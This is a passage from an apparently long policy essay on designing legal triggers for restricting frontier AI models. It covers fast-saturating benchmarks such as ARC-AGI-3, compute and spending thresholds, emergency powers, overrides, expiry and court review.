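| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The first test in the ARC-AGI series remained useful from 2019 to 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The third remained useful for about six months. A legislator might have chosen a score of 50% in April as a sign of extraordinary ability. No model had reached that score by the end of July, but by November several companies had models far above it.

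Part of the jump in September came from a change in the test set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% on a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. With low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% on the standard set-up.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up in July, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported ARC Prize's reply that its official scores left out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. A standard set-up is better for ranking models, but a law about danger should use the highest score testers can obtain, because an attacker will also look for the settings that work best.

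As compute thresholds age, they cover more unremarkable models and can miss capable ones. Kumar and Manning counted two public models above 10^26 operations in April 2025, and their median forecast was 81 by the end of 2028. Many of these will be unremarkable by then. Developers can also reach a given capability with less compute by training more efficiently or by deriving a small model from a large one. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the law may then treat two equally capable models differently.

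In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that companies were turning from larger training runs to techniques such as longer reasoning, just as governments were writing laws that assumed scale was the main source of progress. The link between training compute and capability has weakened but not disappeared. In the Institute for Law & AI's comments to California, Arnold and Bernardo observe that if two models get the same computing power to answer a question, the one trained with more compute tends to do better. Training compute can therefore still serve as a first filter, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends.

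One remedy is to let an agency change the threshold. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that passing a law generally takes more work than changing an agency's rule. A clause stating the law's purpose, of the kind Arnold and Bernardo recommend, could limit what an updated threshold covers to, for example, the most advanced models in at least one field or models that substantially increase a named risk. But an agency that reviewed its tests once a year could have missed the whole rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. For a response threshold, the agency would need the power to replace a test within weeks.

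Another remedy is a threshold that adjusts automatically. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British regulation, suggests covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run at the time. If the largest run took 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and it would rise to 10^27 once someone used 10^28. Kumar and Manning forecast that this kind of threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But it is a poor way to decide when to restrict a model, because a model that can help make a weapon is still dangerous after a competitor trains a larger one.

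Mehta would tie the requirements to the pace of progress. A *Capability Surge Index* would track how fast the leading companies' total compute-at-risk was growing, how fast scores were rising on standard tests of AI agents, and whether models had crossed preset dangerous-capability thresholds. Buffers would grow during a surge and shrink in calmer periods. Mehta would measure the trend over weeks to a few quarters, but a model that crossed a dangerous-capability threshold could face tighter controls at once.

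The regulator would have to respond to the index in public but could still choose the size of the buffers, much as bank regulators do with a standard measure of excess lending. Mehta calls this arrangement "guided discretion".

An index that used the published ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, would have recorded an enormous surge between July 24 and September 2, although some of it came from the different set-up. After a model scored 100%, the same index would have recorded a calm period only because the test could no longer measure improvement. The other inputs would reduce these errors but have faults of their own. Mehta scores a model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far. If a competitor built a system twice as autonomous as that one, an existing model's autonomy factor would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its compute-at-risk would halve, even though the model had not changed.

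Nobody has tested the index or the buffers. Mehta's paper reports no experiments, its weights and thresholds are illustrative, and the proposed calibration exercises have not taken place yet. The proposal is a useful design for requirements that can both tighten and relax, but a legislature could not copy its numbers into a law.

### Dangers missing from the list

A list of triggers contains only the dangers its drafters thought of. The Hugging Face hack fell outside California's definitions, and no law mentioned the kind of bypass that led Commerce to act against Fable 5.

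Better tests do not help if nobody has thought to build the right one. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) illustrates this with a mathematical model in which testers lack the resources to build tests for the more severe dangers. Once a system's abilities reach that level of severity, the chance of detecting each danger drops to 10%, and the testers increasingly underestimate how dangerous the system is.

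Some dangers also do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass its own test, although together they could be dangerous. A spy who stole the company's training methods would not trigger a test of any model either.

The natural remedy is to add a general emergency power to the fixed triggers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act includes one, which would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model without waiting for a particular test score. That power has gaps, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain kinds of harm. Legislators should also state that the fixed triggers do not limit the emergency power. Otherwise a developer could argue in court that legislators had listed the dangers they cared about and meant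 to leave out the rest.

An emergency power gives officials legal authority to act on an unexpected danger, but it does not ensure that they notice the danger or use the power. To reduce inaction, the law could require the regulator to publish a decision within 14 days whenever the government's testing body reports a serious danger that is not on the list. It could also require the regulator to decide, after each use of the power, whether to add a new trigger, so that officials would not have to improvise the next time a similar danger arose.

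### When the required act does harm

A restriction can do more harm than the danger it addresses. Suppose a law suspends any model above a certain hacking score, and a model crosses the threshold in the same week that attackers begin exploiting a flaw in hospital software. Defenders are using the model to find and repair the flaw, but a regulator without discretion would have to take it away from them. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a widely used AI system could handle billions of dollars of commerce a day, so a sudden suspension could also disrupt businesses unconnected to the danger.

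Officials can abuse their position as well. Mehta warns that a regulator could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, demand secret access to their models, or punish a company that had fallen out of political favour. A fixed trigger makes some of this harder, because the regulator cannot invent a new threshold for a company it dislikes. But officials may still choose which model to test first and which doubtful results to pursue.

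A default with an override answers both concerns. Suppose a regulator confirms on May 1 that a model has crossed a threshold. New customers lose access on May 8, unless the regulator first publishes reasons for setting the restriction aside. Vetted defenders keep their access throughout. The restriction lapses on August 6, after 90 days, unless the regulator makes a new finding that the danger remains. From the first day, the developer can ask a court to review the restriction.

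An override that lets the regulator protect the hospitals would also let it excuse a favoured company. If the regulator publishes its reasons, favouritism is easier to spot, since competitors can compare their own treatment. Some reasons would reveal how to misuse the model, so the regulator might have to publish a summary and give the full version to the court. The law could also require a second agency to agree to an override, as the FDIC must when a regulator keeps a critically undercapitalized bank open.

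Another way to limit favouritism is to write the exceptions down beforehand. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model from some duties if, after months of use, it has not materially contributed to the risk in question. They note that an exemption can be permanent or temporary, and can apply automatically or only after a review. More exact criteria give officials less room to favour anyone, but may not cover the next emergency.

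Automatic expiry protects a developer from a restriction that officials have forgotten. It also lets a regulator under pressure drop a restriction without publishing reasons. The legislature has to decide who bears the risk when officials do nothing, which is the public if the restriction ends and the developer if it continues. A fair compromise is to keep the restriction until an independent laboratory can confirm that the safeguards work, and to give the developer a right to a quick court hearing if the laboratory takes too long.

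Court review works only if it is fast. Commerce withdrew its order against Anthropic after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it. A law could require a first ruling within 14 days, although judges would then have to assess technical evidence in a hurry.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think many of these difficulties come from focusing on models. They would instead regulate the largest developers as whole companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Their sample legal text covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced AI. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

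Companies change more slowly than models, so a spending threshold should need fewer updates than one based on compute. Regulators would also not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The rules could require a covered company to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities found in any of its systems, and to report major decisions in between. They could also cover stolen training methods, disloyal employees and risky internal use, none of which depends on a single model's score. A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the attempt would be obvious.

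Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the approach could cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers. Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so this could happen soon after a capability first appears. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by performance, as anything no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That definition would cover a cheap but capable model, but it would need tests that do not go out of date. In April 2025, Arnold and Bernardo preferred thresholds based on compute to ones based on the developer.

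A spending threshold can replace a compute threshold for deciding which companies a law covers, but it cannot replace a response threshold. If a covered company reports that its newest model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, the government still has to decide whether to require an inspection, impose a delay or do nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave such requirements open, though they concede in a note that a trigger for clearly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable if lawmakers wrote it cautiously.

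They wrote that in July 2025, when the evidence about dangerous capabilities was less clear. Since then, OpenAI and AISI have demonstrated hacking abilities that other testers can check. This weakens the argument against a capability trigger for hacking, though the argument remains strong for biology. A combined law could use spending to decide which companies must report and admit inspectors, and test results to decide when the government must act. The required action could also apply to the whole company, such as a security inspection after any of its models crossed a threshold.

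### How a reluctant regulator could use the repairs

If a test flags a popular model and the regulator would rather do nothing, most of these designs give it a lawful way to avoid restricting the model. The legislature can make most of those options harder to use.

| Repair | How the regulator could avoid acting | How the law could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A second test | Choose an easy test or a slow laboratory | Set the standard of proof, the choice of laboratory and a deadline, with release on hold |
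| A penalty for missing data | Excuse the missing data | Treat a missing result as a positive one |
| An agency that updates the threshold | Raise the threshold | Apply a looser threshold only to models reported after the change |
| A surge index with guided discretion | Publish reasons for leaving the buffers alone | Make part of the increase automatic |
| A general emergency power | Leave it unused | Require a published answer by a deadline |
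| An override | Publish reasons for setting the restriction aside | Limit the permitted reasons and require a second agency to agree |
| Expiry | Let the restriction lapse | Require proof that the safeguards work |

The emergency power weakens a tied response the least, because it lets officials do more than the fixed triggers require, and those triggers still apply if officials never use it. The override, expiry and the power to loosen a threshold all let officials do less. Bank supervisors had that freedom in the 1980s when they delayed action against failing banks.

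The more often officials have good reason to use an override, the more discretion it gives back to them. In the opening example, 95 of the 135 flagged models were harmless, so a careful regulator would set the restriction aside in about 70% of cases. Overrides would become routine, and a regulator could excuse one of the 40 dangerous models without attracting much notice. If an independent second test screened the flagged models first, only about 23% of those still flagged would be harmless. Overrides would then be unusual enough for a legislator or a court to ask why the regulator had granted one.
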